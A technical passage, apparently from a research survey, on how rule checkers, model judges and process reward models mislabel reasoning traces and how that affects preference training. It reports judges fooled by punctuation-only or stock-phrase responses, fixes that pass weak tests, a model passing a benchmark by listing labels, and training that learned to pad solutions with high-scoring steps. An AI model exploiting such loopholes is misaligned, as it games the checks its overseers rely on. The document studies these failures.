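A model judge receives the problem, the reference answer and the model's answer, and writes a verdict. It can handle all three of those cases, but it makes other mistakes. Cai and colleagues tested both kinds of checker on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. According to Gupta and Joshi, the rule checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. The model judge did worse on both measures, rejecting 16.2% of the correct answers and accepting 33.6% of the wrong ones.

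These rates affect a set of labels differently depending on how often the model being labelled is right. The table applies them to 1,000 answers, assuming the rates stay the same.

| Answers that are right | Checker | Accepted | Share of accepted that are wrong | Rejected | Share of rejected that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | rule checker | 538 | 0% | 462 | 13% |
| 60% | model judge | 637 | 21% | 363 | 27% |
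| 90% | rule checker | 806 | 0% | 194 | 48% |
| 90% | model judge | 788 | 4% | 212 | 69% |

As a model improves, it makes fewer real mistakes, so false negatives make up a larger share of the checker's rejections. At 90% accuracy, nearly half of the answers the rule checker rejects are right, even though it rejects only a tenth of the correct ones. Many preference pairs would then contrast two correct traces. If recall also falls for stronger models, as Huang and colleagues found, the problem is worse than the table shows.

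Judges also accept responses that contain no answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested responses containing only punctuation or a stock phrase that typically introduces a solution. GPT-4o accepted up to 35% of the punctuation-only responses, and two open models with at least 70 billion parameters, one of them Qwen2.5-72B, accepted one stock phrase 60% to 90% of the time. Yet Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2% on average when Huang and colleagues tested it on 13 kinds of deceptive answer. The rate evidently depends heavily on the wording of the response and of the judge's instructions, so a single figure is a poor guide to how a judge will do elsewhere.

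Some judges have no reference answer, so they must more or less solve the problem themselves. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Zhou and colleagues in which such a judge caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. It also rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

### Why the errors usually go in opposite directions

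A rule checker rejects any answer it can't match to the reference answer. A correct answer can take many forms, so the checker wrongly rejects those its rules don't cover. It rarely accepts a wrong answer, because two different answers seldom become identical after normalisation.

A model judge can accept a wrong answer because it predicts a verdict from the whole text without having to verify the answer, and wrong answers often have the same format and confident tone as right ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that text in the answer can also steer the reasoning that many judges write before their verdict. In their tests, judges trained to give only a verdict were much harder to fool.

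Rules can also accept wrong answers, as when a numeric tolerance accepts 10,001 for 10,000 or when a rule tests something easier than the task. Gupta and Joshi describe a benchmark, studied by Helff and colleagues, in which models must infer a general rule from labelled examples but are checked only on the labels they predict. A model can pass by listing the labels case by case, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Models used as checkers can also reject correct answers. El Mansouri and colleagues found that AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematics solutions, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted, however, and may have been easier to spot than a model's own mistakes.

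Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends on what it tests and who built it. That seems right, so advice to use rules or a judge is poor unless it takes the task into account.

### When the reference answer is wrong

Even a perfect comparison gives the wrong label if the reference answer is wrong. When Zhu and Kang tried to build a set of bad labels from a model's answers that had been marked wrong, 16.4% of those answers turned out to be correct, because the reference was incomplete or the comparison had failed. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhu and Kang also found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of text-to-SQL problems. Liu and colleagues used text-to-SQL problems when they found that DPO needed chains of thought. They compared models on the same problems, so their results may hold despite many such errors, but the absolute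 scores are less trustworthy.

A problem with a wrong reference answer contributes either no preference pairs or pairs whose chosen trace is incorrect, so the effect is worse than one would expect from the error rate. Suppose the reference for the face-mask problem were 14 instead of 12. If every trace reached 12, the checker would reject them all, and the problem would drop out because it had no accepted trace. If some traces made the slip and reached 14, the checker would accept those and reject the sound ones.

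A model judge that compares answers with a reference doesn't help when the reference itself is wrong. Ma and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash attempt each question eight times and dropped the questions where no attempt matched the reference. This should remove most wrong references, except those where Gemini makes the same mistake. It also removes good questions that are too hard for Gemini, which may be the most useful ones for training a strong model.

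### Programs and proofs

For programming problems, the checker usually runs the program on a set of test inputs and compares the outputs with the expected outputs. This avoids the problem of notation, but tests cover only some of the possible inputs, so they tend to err by accepting incorrect programs. For example, a function that should return the largest number in a list but returns the last one passes every test in which the list is sorted in ascending order.

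Gupta and Joshi collect several measurements of how often automatic checkers misjudge answers. In 2023, Liu, Xia, Wang and Zhang expanded the tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, about 80-fold, and the measured success rates of models fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%. They also found errors in 11% of the reference solutions. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix bugs in real software, Rajan (2026) reports that a program found an incorrect fix that passed the tests on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with a single attempt, and on 28.5% when it could keep trying. These figures count the tasks that have a loophole, which a model trying to fix the bug would presumably hit less often.

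Stricter tests can also reject correct code. MBPP is another set of short problems with an original and an extended test suite. The original tests accept 15.3% of the programs that the extended tests reject, but on inspection only about half of that 15.3% were wrong. When Rajan had language models write better tests for the software tasks, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference fix.

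Computer-checked proofs are the most reliable kind of label. In a language such as Lean, the author writes a theorem and its proof formally, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement is proved, but the kernel can't check whether that statement means the same as the original problem. For example, Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Translating a problem about differences into natural numbers may therefore produce a theorem that is false or much easier than the problem. A statement can also have assumptions that contradict each other, in which case any conclusion can be proved from them.

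Such mistakes are common enough to matter. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five Lean benchmarks and reported 4,833 findings, 398 of which they confirmed by machine proof. Some were trivially true statements, which raise a model's score, and others were statements that no one can prove, which lower it. Translation is also the weak point when a model does it. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates ordinary answers into Lean before proving them, with a precision of 84.5%, well below the 99% of rule checkers in mathematics.

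### What the remedies fix

The easiest remedy is to normalise answers. Many of Math-Verify's errors came from full stops and line breaks, so a few lines of code would remove a large share of them. The Skywork project did something similar by comparing the parsed answer with the reference as text before calling Math-Verify's comparison. These fixes only handle differences that someone has anticipated.

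Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to classify whether an answer matches its reference, using 159,000 answers, half of them correct. TinyV rechecks only the answers that the rule checker rejects, so it added just 6% to the computational overhead of reinforcement learning. It can therefore fix false negatives but not false positives, and it may introduce new false positives. Gupta and Joshi point out that its false positive rate is unreported. Models trained with TinyV scored 2.6 to 2.8 points higher on average, although much of that gain came from a benchmark that Xu and colleagues had built from hard-to-check answers.

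Huang and colleagues tested the same arrangement, which they call a hybrid checker, with several judges. With one general-purpose judge, the hybrid checker raised recall by about 3 points over rules alone and kept precision above 0.98. The table shows how four judges did on the mathematics answers that Math-Verify hadn't accepted. The last column gives each judge's worst result on six kinds of deceptive answer.

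| Judge | Precision | Recall | Deceptive answers accepted, worst kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 | 0.51 | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.79 | 0.59 | 42.9% |
| General-Reasoner's verifier (1.5B) | 0.90 | 0.86 | 28.5% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.1% |

Ma and colleagues trained the General-Reasoner verifier, which writes a short chain of thought before its verdict, on verdicts from Gemini 2.0. They report that it agrees closely with Gemini 2.0 Flash, far more than rules do. That agreement alone is weak evidence of accuracy because the verifier learned from the same family of models, but here it also has the best recall against labels from GPT-4o. It is still easy to fool, whereas almost nothing fooled xVerify, which gives a verdict without writing any reasoning. A judge used to train a model needs both accuracy on ordinary answers and resistance to deception, because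 one does not guarantee the other.

A hybrid checker suits preference pairs particularly well, because doubtful traces can be left out. About 17% of the answers that Math-Verify rejected in this test were correct. Of every 100 rejected answers, the General-Reasoner verifier would accept about 16, including 15 of the 17 correct ones. One could leave out those 16, take chosen traces only from the answers that the rules accept, and take rejected traces from the remaining 84. About 3% of the rejected traces would then be correct instead of 17%, and none of the verifier's false positives would be used as chosen traces. Reinforcement learning could also leave out doubtful traces, but it would spend compute generating them each time.

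Judges tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than expected. Kohli (2026) estimated that the combined votes of nine leading models carry about as much information as the votes of two independent judges.

In the methods so far, people decide which rules to write. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) automates that step. It runs a judge on 5,000 labelled examples, groups the judge's recurring errors, and drafts a rule for each group, along with examples where the rule should and shouldn't apply. If code can express the rule, it becomes a small program that answers "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain". Otherwise it becomes guidance in the judge's prompt. The system keeps a program only if it introduces no new errors on the 5,000 examples. Afterwards, the programs run first, and the judge, GPT-5.4-Mini, grades only the answers on which they all abstain.

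This is aimed at cases where the question determines whether two answers are equivalent. For example, if the correct answer is 1 + π, then 1 + 3.14 is wrong in an exact calculation but may be fine in an applied problem that expects a rounded value. The table gives average accuracy over four benchmarks whose answers are difficult to check.

| Checker | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 57.4% |
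| Math-Verify | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini with the benchmarks' own prompts | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini with AutoVerifier's prompt | 91.3% |
| The same, with AutoVerifier's programs | 93.1% |

Most of the improvement over Math-Verify comes from using a capable judge. The learned programs add 1.8 points and save 32% of the calls to the judge. AutoVerifier averages 93.0% on the three benchmarks for which CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B has scores, while CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B, a much smaller model that can run calculations, averages 92.7%. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless describe the lead over earlier checkers as large.

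## What if the answer is right and the reasoning is wrong?

Even a perfect answer checker would accept the lucky trace in the face-mask problem, which reaches the correct answer of 12 using the false claim that a day contains two days.

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, describe the problem with two probabilities. The model reasons validly with probability $\alpha$, and invalid reasoning still reaches the right answer with probability $\varepsilon$. If valid reasoning always succeeds, accuracy is $\alpha+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)$, so the share of right answers that rest on flawed reasoning is

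$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}{\alpha+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}.$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$, the chance that flawed reasoning reaches the right answer, is 0.2. On easy problems, where the model reasons validly 90% of the time, about 2% of its right answers come from flawed reasoning. On hard problems, where it reasons validly 20% of the time, about 44% do. Hard problems also yield few traces with right answers, and if there is only one, it becomes the chosen trace in every preference pair for that problem.

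### How a faulty argument reaches the right answer

Faulty reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem in which a point goes through the same sequence of moves six times and the model has to find where it started. The model undid only two rounds, but its answer was still right because two rounds happen to return any point to where it began, so undoing two gives the same result as undoing six.

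A model can also guess the right answer. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example where the task is to maximise $|a|+|b|+|c|$ for a quadratic $ax^2+bx+c$ that stays between −1 and 1 when $x$ is between 0 and 1. The model assumed values for the quadratic at three points and got 17, which is the correct maximum. It checked that this quadratic met the constraint, but never showed that no other quadratic does better.

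Other traces contain no working. For one competition problem, Llama-3.1-70B wrote a series of headings such as "Simplify the formula", carried out none of the steps, and then gave the correct answer, 245.

The model may have seen the answer before. Mang and colleagues tested this by making a model answer without reasoning and collecting its 64 most probable answers. Depending on the benchmark, the right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems. On AIME, where answers run from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include it about 6% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the right one for 83% of problems where its trace had jumped to the answer without explanation, and for 63% of problems where the trace had other kinds of flaw. Mang and colleagues suspect memorisation, but they acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. Having the right answer among 64 candidates also doesn't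 show that the model knew which one was right.

### What counts as a flaw?

Wang and colleagues had annotators check each solution step by step for four kinds of flaw:

- a jump in reasoning, where essential steps are missing
- a logical error, such as an unjustified assumption
- a calculation error
- a conceptual error, such as misreading the problem.

The annotators could ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer.

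Mang and colleagues sorted reasoning flaws into six types and included harmless errors. The table shows their counts for Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers.

| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | divides by $x$ without checking that it isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | tests a few cases and claims the rule for all | 21 |
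| Miracle steps | writes the right expression after steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the best case | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | finds −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Neglected preconditions and outcome irrelevance make up 49 of the 131 flaws, so a more lenient standard could remove more than a third of them. One trace that Mang and colleagues counted as flawed derives the answer correctly and then makes a mistake in an optional final check, which Wang and colleagues' annotators could have passed. Their own standard is not clear-cut either, because one of their examples of a calculation error is a trace that calculates $\sqrt[3]{4}+\sqrt[3]{2}+1$ as 3.318 instead of 3.847, when only the whole-number part mattered.

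A model trained on derivations with harmless slips would still learn mostly from good examples, whereas one trained on miracle steps would learn to assert answers without support.

### How often does it happen?

Mang and colleagues sampled 680 traces, four for each of 170 problems from four benchmarks. Four doctoral students with training in advanced mathematics dropped five problems that they couldn't judge reliably and read the remaining traces. They found flaws in 152 of the 403 traces with right answers, or 38%. The counts by type of flaw add up to 131, and Mang and colleagues don't explain the difference. The students also read traces from a second version of the model, trained with a different reward. The next table combines the results for both versions. AMC is a high-school competition that leads to AIME.

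| Benchmark | Right answers | Flawed reasoning | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 316 | 44 | 14% |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 29 | 41% |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 107 | 45% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 124 | 53% |

The share is lowest on MATH, the easiest of the four, as the formula predicts. But it is no higher on AIME than on the easier AMC, so difficulty isn't the only factor. AIME answers can be any whole number up to 999, which may make them harder to get right by accident.

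Wang and colleagues also found that the share of flawed solutions rose with difficulty. They used 100 problems from MATH, 100 from the olympiad-level benchmark Omni-MATH and 90 from AIME. For these comparisons, they sampled 256 solutions per problem and used a reward model to pick the best. Sampling more solutions did not close the gap between accuracy judged by final answer and accuracy judged by human readers. On AIME, general-purpose models had a higher share of flawed solutions than models specialised in mathematics. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math had a lower share than Llama-3.1-70B, which skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

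Ye and colleagues used Claude as the judge instead of people. In 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Claude found flawed reasoning behind 26% of the right answers. After reinforcement learning on final answers, the share of right answers with flawed reasoning was 8% on test problems, compared with the 38% that Mang and colleagues found after similar training. Ye and colleagues also asked about any flaw, including arithmetic slips, so a looser definition doesn't obviously explain the gap. The models, problems and judges all differed, so the rate in one study is a poor guide to the rate in another.

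Stronger models also reach right answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues picked 32 problems that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. They then gave these problems to leading models from September 2025. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These problems lend themselves to shortcuts, so the rates on ordinary problems should be lower. o4-mini's solutions were very terse, which made its reasoning hard to check.

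### Estimating whether a step is correct

The most direct remedy is to have people label the steps, as both Uesato and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues did. But human labels are expensive, and annotators don't always agree. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) mentions a dataset of commonsense reasoning where agreement between annotators was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

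Math-Shepherd, a 2023 method, replaces the annotators with sampling. It stops a trace after a given step, has a model finish the solution several times, and uses the proportion of continuations that reach the right answer as an estimate of the step's value. The table applies this to steps from the face-mask problem, with made-up but plausible counts of correct continuations.

| Last step kept | Sound? | Continuations that reach 12 | Estimate |
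|---|---|---|---|
| "3 × 2 = 6 masks a day" | yes | 8 of 8 | 1.00 |
| "There are 2 days in a day" | no | 7 of 8 | 0.88 |
| "6 × 2 = 14" | no | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |

The false statement about days scores almost as well as the sound step because the model multiplies by two anyway. The wrong multiplication scores much lower, although two continuations corrected it. The method measures whether the model can still reach the answer from a step, not whether the step is true.

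Turning the estimate into a label requires a threshold. The next table gives the probability that a step gets the label "correct" under three possible rules, with eight continuations.

| Chance that one continuation succeeds | At least 1 of 8 | At least 4 of 8 | All 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 0.5% | about 0% |
| 30% | 94% | 19% | about 0% |
| 70% | almost 100% | 94% | 6% |
| 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 43% |

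Under the loosest rule, a wrong step usually passes even if the model recovers from it only one time in ten. Stricter rules catch more wrong steps, but they also reject sound ones. For example, if the model solves a problem 30% of the time, a sound first step would fail the middle rule about four times in five. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a strict version that requires a step to be consistent with a right answer across at least eight continuations.

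No threshold fixes the underlying problem, which probably gets worse as models improve. Reasoning models learn to check their work and backtrack, so they recover from more of the mistakes in the text they are asked to continue. Wang and colleagues add that a continuation can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and the method still counts it as a success.

### Models that judge steps

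A process reward model learns from step labels to score new steps, given the problem and the steps so far. Running it takes much less compute than sampling continuations for every step. The score for a whole trace is usually the minimum or the average of its step scores. If nine steps score 1 and one fatal step scores 0, the minimum is 0 but the average is 0.9. Ye and colleagues found that wrong answers often come with several correct steps, which can raise the average.

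A reasoning model can do the same job without special training. When prompted, it writes an analysis and then a verdict. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* compares the two approaches on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first mistake, if there is one. The F1 score, out of 100, is lower when a judge misses a mistake, points to the wrong step, or reports a mistake in a sound solution.

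| Judge | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's process reward model, 7B | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Process reward model trained on Lightman and colleagues' labels, 7B | 68.4 | 43.6 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, whole solution at once | 83.9 | 67.7 | 75.5 |
| The same, one step at a time | 80.3 | 75.0 | 78.6 |
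| The same, one step at a time with majority voting | 86.6 | 80.3 | 82.8 |
| o1-mini, whole solution at once | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The process reward model trained on human labels does far better than Math-Shepherd's. This result is consistent with the weaknesses of the continuation method, but the two models started from different base models, so the comparison is not controlled. When the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model judges each step separately, it matches a process reward model more than twice its size, but it has to write a new chain of thought for every step.

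Flawed reasoning is harder to catch when the answer is right. Mang and colleagues report that an open process reward model detected such cases with an F1 score of 0.38 (on a scale from 0 to 1), while a 4-billion-parameter language model given a list of the six flaw types reached 0.55. Wang and colleagues built a set of 453 solutions to test the same ability and found that even GPT-4o did poorly on it.

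### How often do judges reject sound reasoning?

Mang and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with their annotators on 859 traces with right answers. Gemini missed 9 of the 304 traces that the annotators considered flawed (3%) and flagged 93 of the 555 that they considered sound (17%). The second rate is high for anyone who wants to keep the sound traces, although Mang and colleagues describe these false positives as very few.

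The problem is worst where most reasoning is sound. On MATH, the annotators had approved 50 of the 94 traces that Gemini flagged, so discarding every flagged trace would remove more sound traces than flawed ones. Some of the 50 may contain flaws that the annotators missed, in which case Gemini is more accurate than these counts suggest and the human labels are less reliable.

Those figures are for whole solutions, and rates for single steps are lower. ProcessBench solutions average 7.56 steps. If errors were independent, a judge that wrongly flagged 2.4% of sound steps would reject about 17% of sound solutions of that length. Long reasoning traces have many more steps, so a judge needs a very low error rate per step to be useful on them.

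*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* found a similar pattern when it compared verdicts with final answers. Judging step by step gave higher precision but lower recall than judging the solution as a whole. If every step passed, the answer was seldom wrong, but step-by-step judging also rejected more solutions with right answers.

When building preference pairs, the harm from mistaken flags depends on what happens to the flagged traces. Leaving them out wastes some good data. Using them as rejected traces would train the model away from sound reasoning about one time in four, based on Gemini's overall rate of 93 mistaken flags out of 388.

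### Training on one step at a time

Step-DPO, which Lai and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds step labels into the pairs by contrasting a correct and an incorrect next step after the same correct beginning. This allows pairs that outcome labels can never produce, in which both steps give the right answer and only the reasoning differs. After "3 × 2 = 6 masks a day", for example, the chosen step could be "Over 2 days that is 6 × 2 = 12" and the rejected one "There are 2 days in a day, so 6 × 2 = 12". When two whole traces share everything up to their last step, as the sound trace and the slip do, Step-DPO works the same as ordinary DPO. It helps most when a lot of text follows the first mistake, since ordinary DPO would lower the probability of all that text too.

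The quality of the pairs depends on how mistakes are found, because the weaknesses of each labelling method carry over into them. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), Step-DPO relies on stronger language models to label the steps, while some other methods use tree search and the model's own ratings. *Full-Step-DPO* trains on every step, weighted by scores from a process reward model.

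*GPO* (2025) compares ordinary DPO with a version that concentrates training on critical steps. That version scored higher on all seven measures, by 1.1 to 6.7 points and about 4 on average. The two largest gains look like two more right answers out of 30. The scores measure only answers, and the theory behind the method doesn't involve valid reasoning either. The method ranks steps by their advantage, which is how much a step raises the expected reward compared with the average alternative. *GPO* proves that, with this ranking, training on single steps has the same optimum as making each step more likely in proportion to $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is the advantage. At $\beta=0.1$, a step that raises the chance of success by 0.2 gets a weight of 7.4, and one that lowers it by 0.2 gets 0.14. If success means a right final answer, a lucky guess can have a large advantage and so get a large weight.

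### Pairs from a search tree

*Chain of Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024) builds pairs of chosen and rejected steps without using known answers. At each point in a solution, the model writes ten possible next steps and rates whether each is likely to help. The search keeps the five best and continues from them until it reaches final answers. Every step on a selected path becomes a chosen step, and the alternatives that branched off at the same point become rejected steps.

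This method may reject a reasonable step that the search didn't follow to the end, and the rejected step can even have a higher rating than the chosen one. When Zhang and colleagues rejected only the lowest-rated alternatives, the results barely changed.

Tests of the method covered three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and seven datasets of question answering, fact checking and simple arithmetic. Accuracy was on average 4.3 points higher than before training and 2.7 points higher than with training to imitate the selected paths. The trained models roughly matched the full tree search, which took more than 50 times as long per question. But with pairs from fewer than 80 questions, one model did worse than before training.

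There is less evidence for the comparison with whole-trace pairs, which used one dataset, Bamboogle, and one model, Llama-2-7B. Training on pairs of complete paths from the same search gave accuracy 4.6% lower, in relative terms, than training on pairs of steps. The step-trained model scored 32.0%, so the difference is about 1.5 points, or two of Bamboogle's 125 questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the paths' shared openings, which made up 28% of their length and cancel in the DPO loss. Their method trains on each shared step in a separate pair, at the point where the search chose it over the alternatives. Step-DPO does not train on the shared steps because it assumes they are already correct.

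Zhang and colleagues measured only answer accuracy. Their model could have learned to take better steps, or simply to write more of the kind of step it already rated highly.

### Filtering out suspicious traces

Most of the methods that measured reasoning as well as answers used reinforcement learning, not preference pairs. Ye and colleagues used a process reward model to choose which traces to train on. They sampled more traces than they needed and separated them by whether the final answer was right. They kept the right-answer traces whose steps had the highest average score, along with either the lowest-scoring wrong-answer traces or a random selection of them.

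The filter is only moderately accurate. When it removed the lower-scoring half of the right answers, it removed 66% of the flawed traces, whereas removing half at random would remove 50%. This would reduce the share of flawed traces from 26% to about 18%, but it would also remove about 44% of the sound ones.

The table compares average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after training. The second column shows results for training that rewards only final answers, and the third shows results for training that adds the step scores to that reward.

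| Model | Answers only | Step scores added | Filter right answers | Filter both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Adding the step scores to the reward made every model worse. The models learned to write long, repetitive solutions full of steps that the process reward model scored highly. Filtering avoids most of this because it uses the scores only to choose which traces to keep. Its gains are small, though, and for the 7-billion-parameter model, most of the 1.8-point improvement came from one benchmark, AMC 2023.

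Claude flagged flawed reasoning in 6% of right answers with filtering and 8% without. If Claude wrongly flags even a few per cent of sound traces, as Gemini did in the other study, those mistakes would make up much of both figures. Ye and colleagues also sampled eight continuations from each step and found that the filtered model's steps led to right answers more often. But this test, like all continuation estimates, rewards steps that lead to the right answer whether or not they are valid.

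### Grading with a rubric

Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with a grade for the whole solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a 10-point marking scheme for each problem, designed to penalise the six types of flaw without favouring one method of solution. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to apply the schemes and used its grades as the reward in reinforcement learning. This takes one call to Gemini per problem, whereas grading every step of ten solutions would take about 200 calls. The grader's F1 score at catching flawed traces was 0.69, compared with 0.38 for the process reward model. However, 18% of the traces that the grader gave full marks were flawed.

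On AIME 2024, the share of problems where at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a right answer and sound reasoning rose from 26.7% with outcome rewards to 62.6% with rubric rewards. Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer and more detailed solutions.

Gemini wrote the marking schemes and judged the solutions for both results. Its rare misses matter when there are 1,024 attempts. If 30 attempts at a problem reached the right answer, all through flawed reasoning, a judge that missed 3% of flawed solutions would pass at least one of them about 60% of the time. The count of miracle steps also excludes every trace that Gemini gave full marks, so it covers only flaws that could be detected with the marking scheme.

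The human labels give a more modest picture. They come from about 660 traces per model, on the same problems.

| Reward used in training | Right answers | Sound reasoning | Flawed reasoning | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 403 | 251 | 152 | 38% |
| Rubric | 457 | 304 | 153 | 33% |

Rubric training produced 53 more solutions that people judged sound, but the number of right answers with flawed reasoning stayed the same.

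## What do wrong labels do to the trained model?

However researchers check answers or reasoning, some wrong labels stay in the data and spoil the preference pairs built from them.

### How label errors become bad pairs

Let $p$ be the share of attempts in which the model reaches the right answer. Let $f_+$ be the share of incorrect traces that the checker accepts, and $f_-$ the share of correct traces that it rejects. Then the share of accepted traces that are correct, $a$, and the share of rejected traces that are correct, $b$, are

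$$a=\frac{p(1-f_-)}{p(1-f_-)+(1-p)f_+},\qquad b=\frac{p f_-}{p f_-+(1-p)(1-f_+)}.$$

If the checker's errors on the two traces are independent, a pair has the right order with probability $a(1-b)$ and the reverse order with probability $(1-a)b$. In all other pairs, both traces are correct or both are incorrect.

A rule checker might reject 14% of correct answers and accept 1% of wrong ones. If the model solves half its attempts, about 12% of the traces this checker labels incorrect are actually correct. If the model solves 90%, that share rises to about 56%. The table gives the corresponding figures for pairs, both for this checker and for the model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

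| Checker | Attempts solved | Right order | Reversed | Both correct | Both incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 2% | 64% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 36% |
| Rule checker | 50% | 87% | 0.1% | 12% | 1% |
| Rule checker | 90% | 44% | 0.1% | 56% | 0.1% |
| Model judge | 20% | 36% | 4% | 2% | 58% |
| Model judge | 50% | 57% | 6% | 14% | 23% |
| Model judge | 90% | 30% | 3% | 66% | 1% |

The rule checker hardly ever reverses a pair. Its bad pairs contain two correct traces on easy problems and two incorrect traces on very hard ones. It accepts only 1% of wrong answers, but very hard problems have 49 incorrect traces for every correct one. The judge reverses more pairs, but pairs of two correct or two incorrect traces are still far more common. For both checkers, the labels are most useful on problems of medium difficulty.

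A pair can teach the model something even when both traces are correct or both are incorrect, because the checker doesn't choose between them at random. When both are correct, a rule checker favours the trace whose answer it can parse, so these pairs probably teach the model to write answers the checker can parse, which is fairly harmless. When both are incorrect and a judge accepts one, DPO reinforces whatever made that trace convincing, which is worse.

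*Mining or Synthesis?* measured how false positives increase with problem difficulty. Human experts rechecked traces that a checker had accepted, and judged 28% to be false positives on problems where two attempts were enough to make a pair, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. These rates are so far above 1% that the experts were probably counting faulty reasoning as well as wrong answers. Sampling more traces per problem therefore adds pairs, but many of them are bad. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, repeated DPO with 2 samples per problem produced 5,246 pairs and an average mathematics score of 21.7%, while 16 samples produced 16,241 pairs and a score of 20.7%. The difference in score is small, and false positives may not be the only cause, since the larger samples also contain more traces that the model would rarely write.

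### Errors that cluster by problem

The table assumes independent errors, which is doubtful. If a checker can't parse the reference answer to a problem, it may reject every correct trace for that problem. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, tested this on 24,998 problems with eight traces each from Qwen2.5-1.5B. (GRPO is a common form of reinforcement learning that compares each trace with others for the same problem.) The correlation between errors on the same problem was 0.53, where 0 would mean no clustering. By a standard formula from survey sampling, eight labels with this correlation are worth

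$$\frac{8}{1+7\times 0.53}\approx 1.7$$

independent ones. The correlation was 0.69 for answers containing square roots and about zero for answers with units. Part of it may come from differences in difficulty between problems, which Xin did not try to separate out.

When false negatives cluster on certain problems, there are fewer bad pairs, but some problems drop out of the training data. As an extreme case, suppose the rule checker's 14% false negative rate comes entirely from 14% of the problems, where it rejects every correct answer. Those problems would usually have no accepted trace and so give no pairs, and the rest would have no false negatives. The 56% of pairs that contrast two correct traces would disappear. However, the lost problems may be the ones with the most complicated answers. A rare false positive on one of them would also do more damage than usual, because nearly every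 trace it could be paired with is correct.

There is evidence of such losses from early in one reinforcement learning run on hard problems. The rule checker that Xu and colleagues used found no correct trace for 50% of the problems, but that share fell to 35% when language models relabelled the same traces. Real data probably lies between the independent case and the extreme one.

### What reversed pairs do to the loss

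Lin (2026), in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, points out that reversed pairs can gain influence after the first update, as the model gets better at telling the traces apart. Once the model favours the correct trace by a margin of $m$, a correctly ordered pair has a weight of $\sigma(-m)$ and a reversed one has a weight of $\sigma(m)$, which is $e^m$ times as large.

Suppose a share $\eta$ of otherwise similar pairs is reversed. The average loss is

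$$(1-\eta)\log(1+e^{-m})+\eta\log(1+e^{m}),$$

and it is lowest where the two pushes balance, at

$$m=\ln\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}.$$

When no pairs are reversed, the optimal margin under correctness labels is infinite, and label noise makes it finite. *ROPO* (2024), a paper on noisy preferences, proves more generally that flipped labels move the probability that the best model prefers the better response towards one half, in proportion to the flip rate $\eta$.

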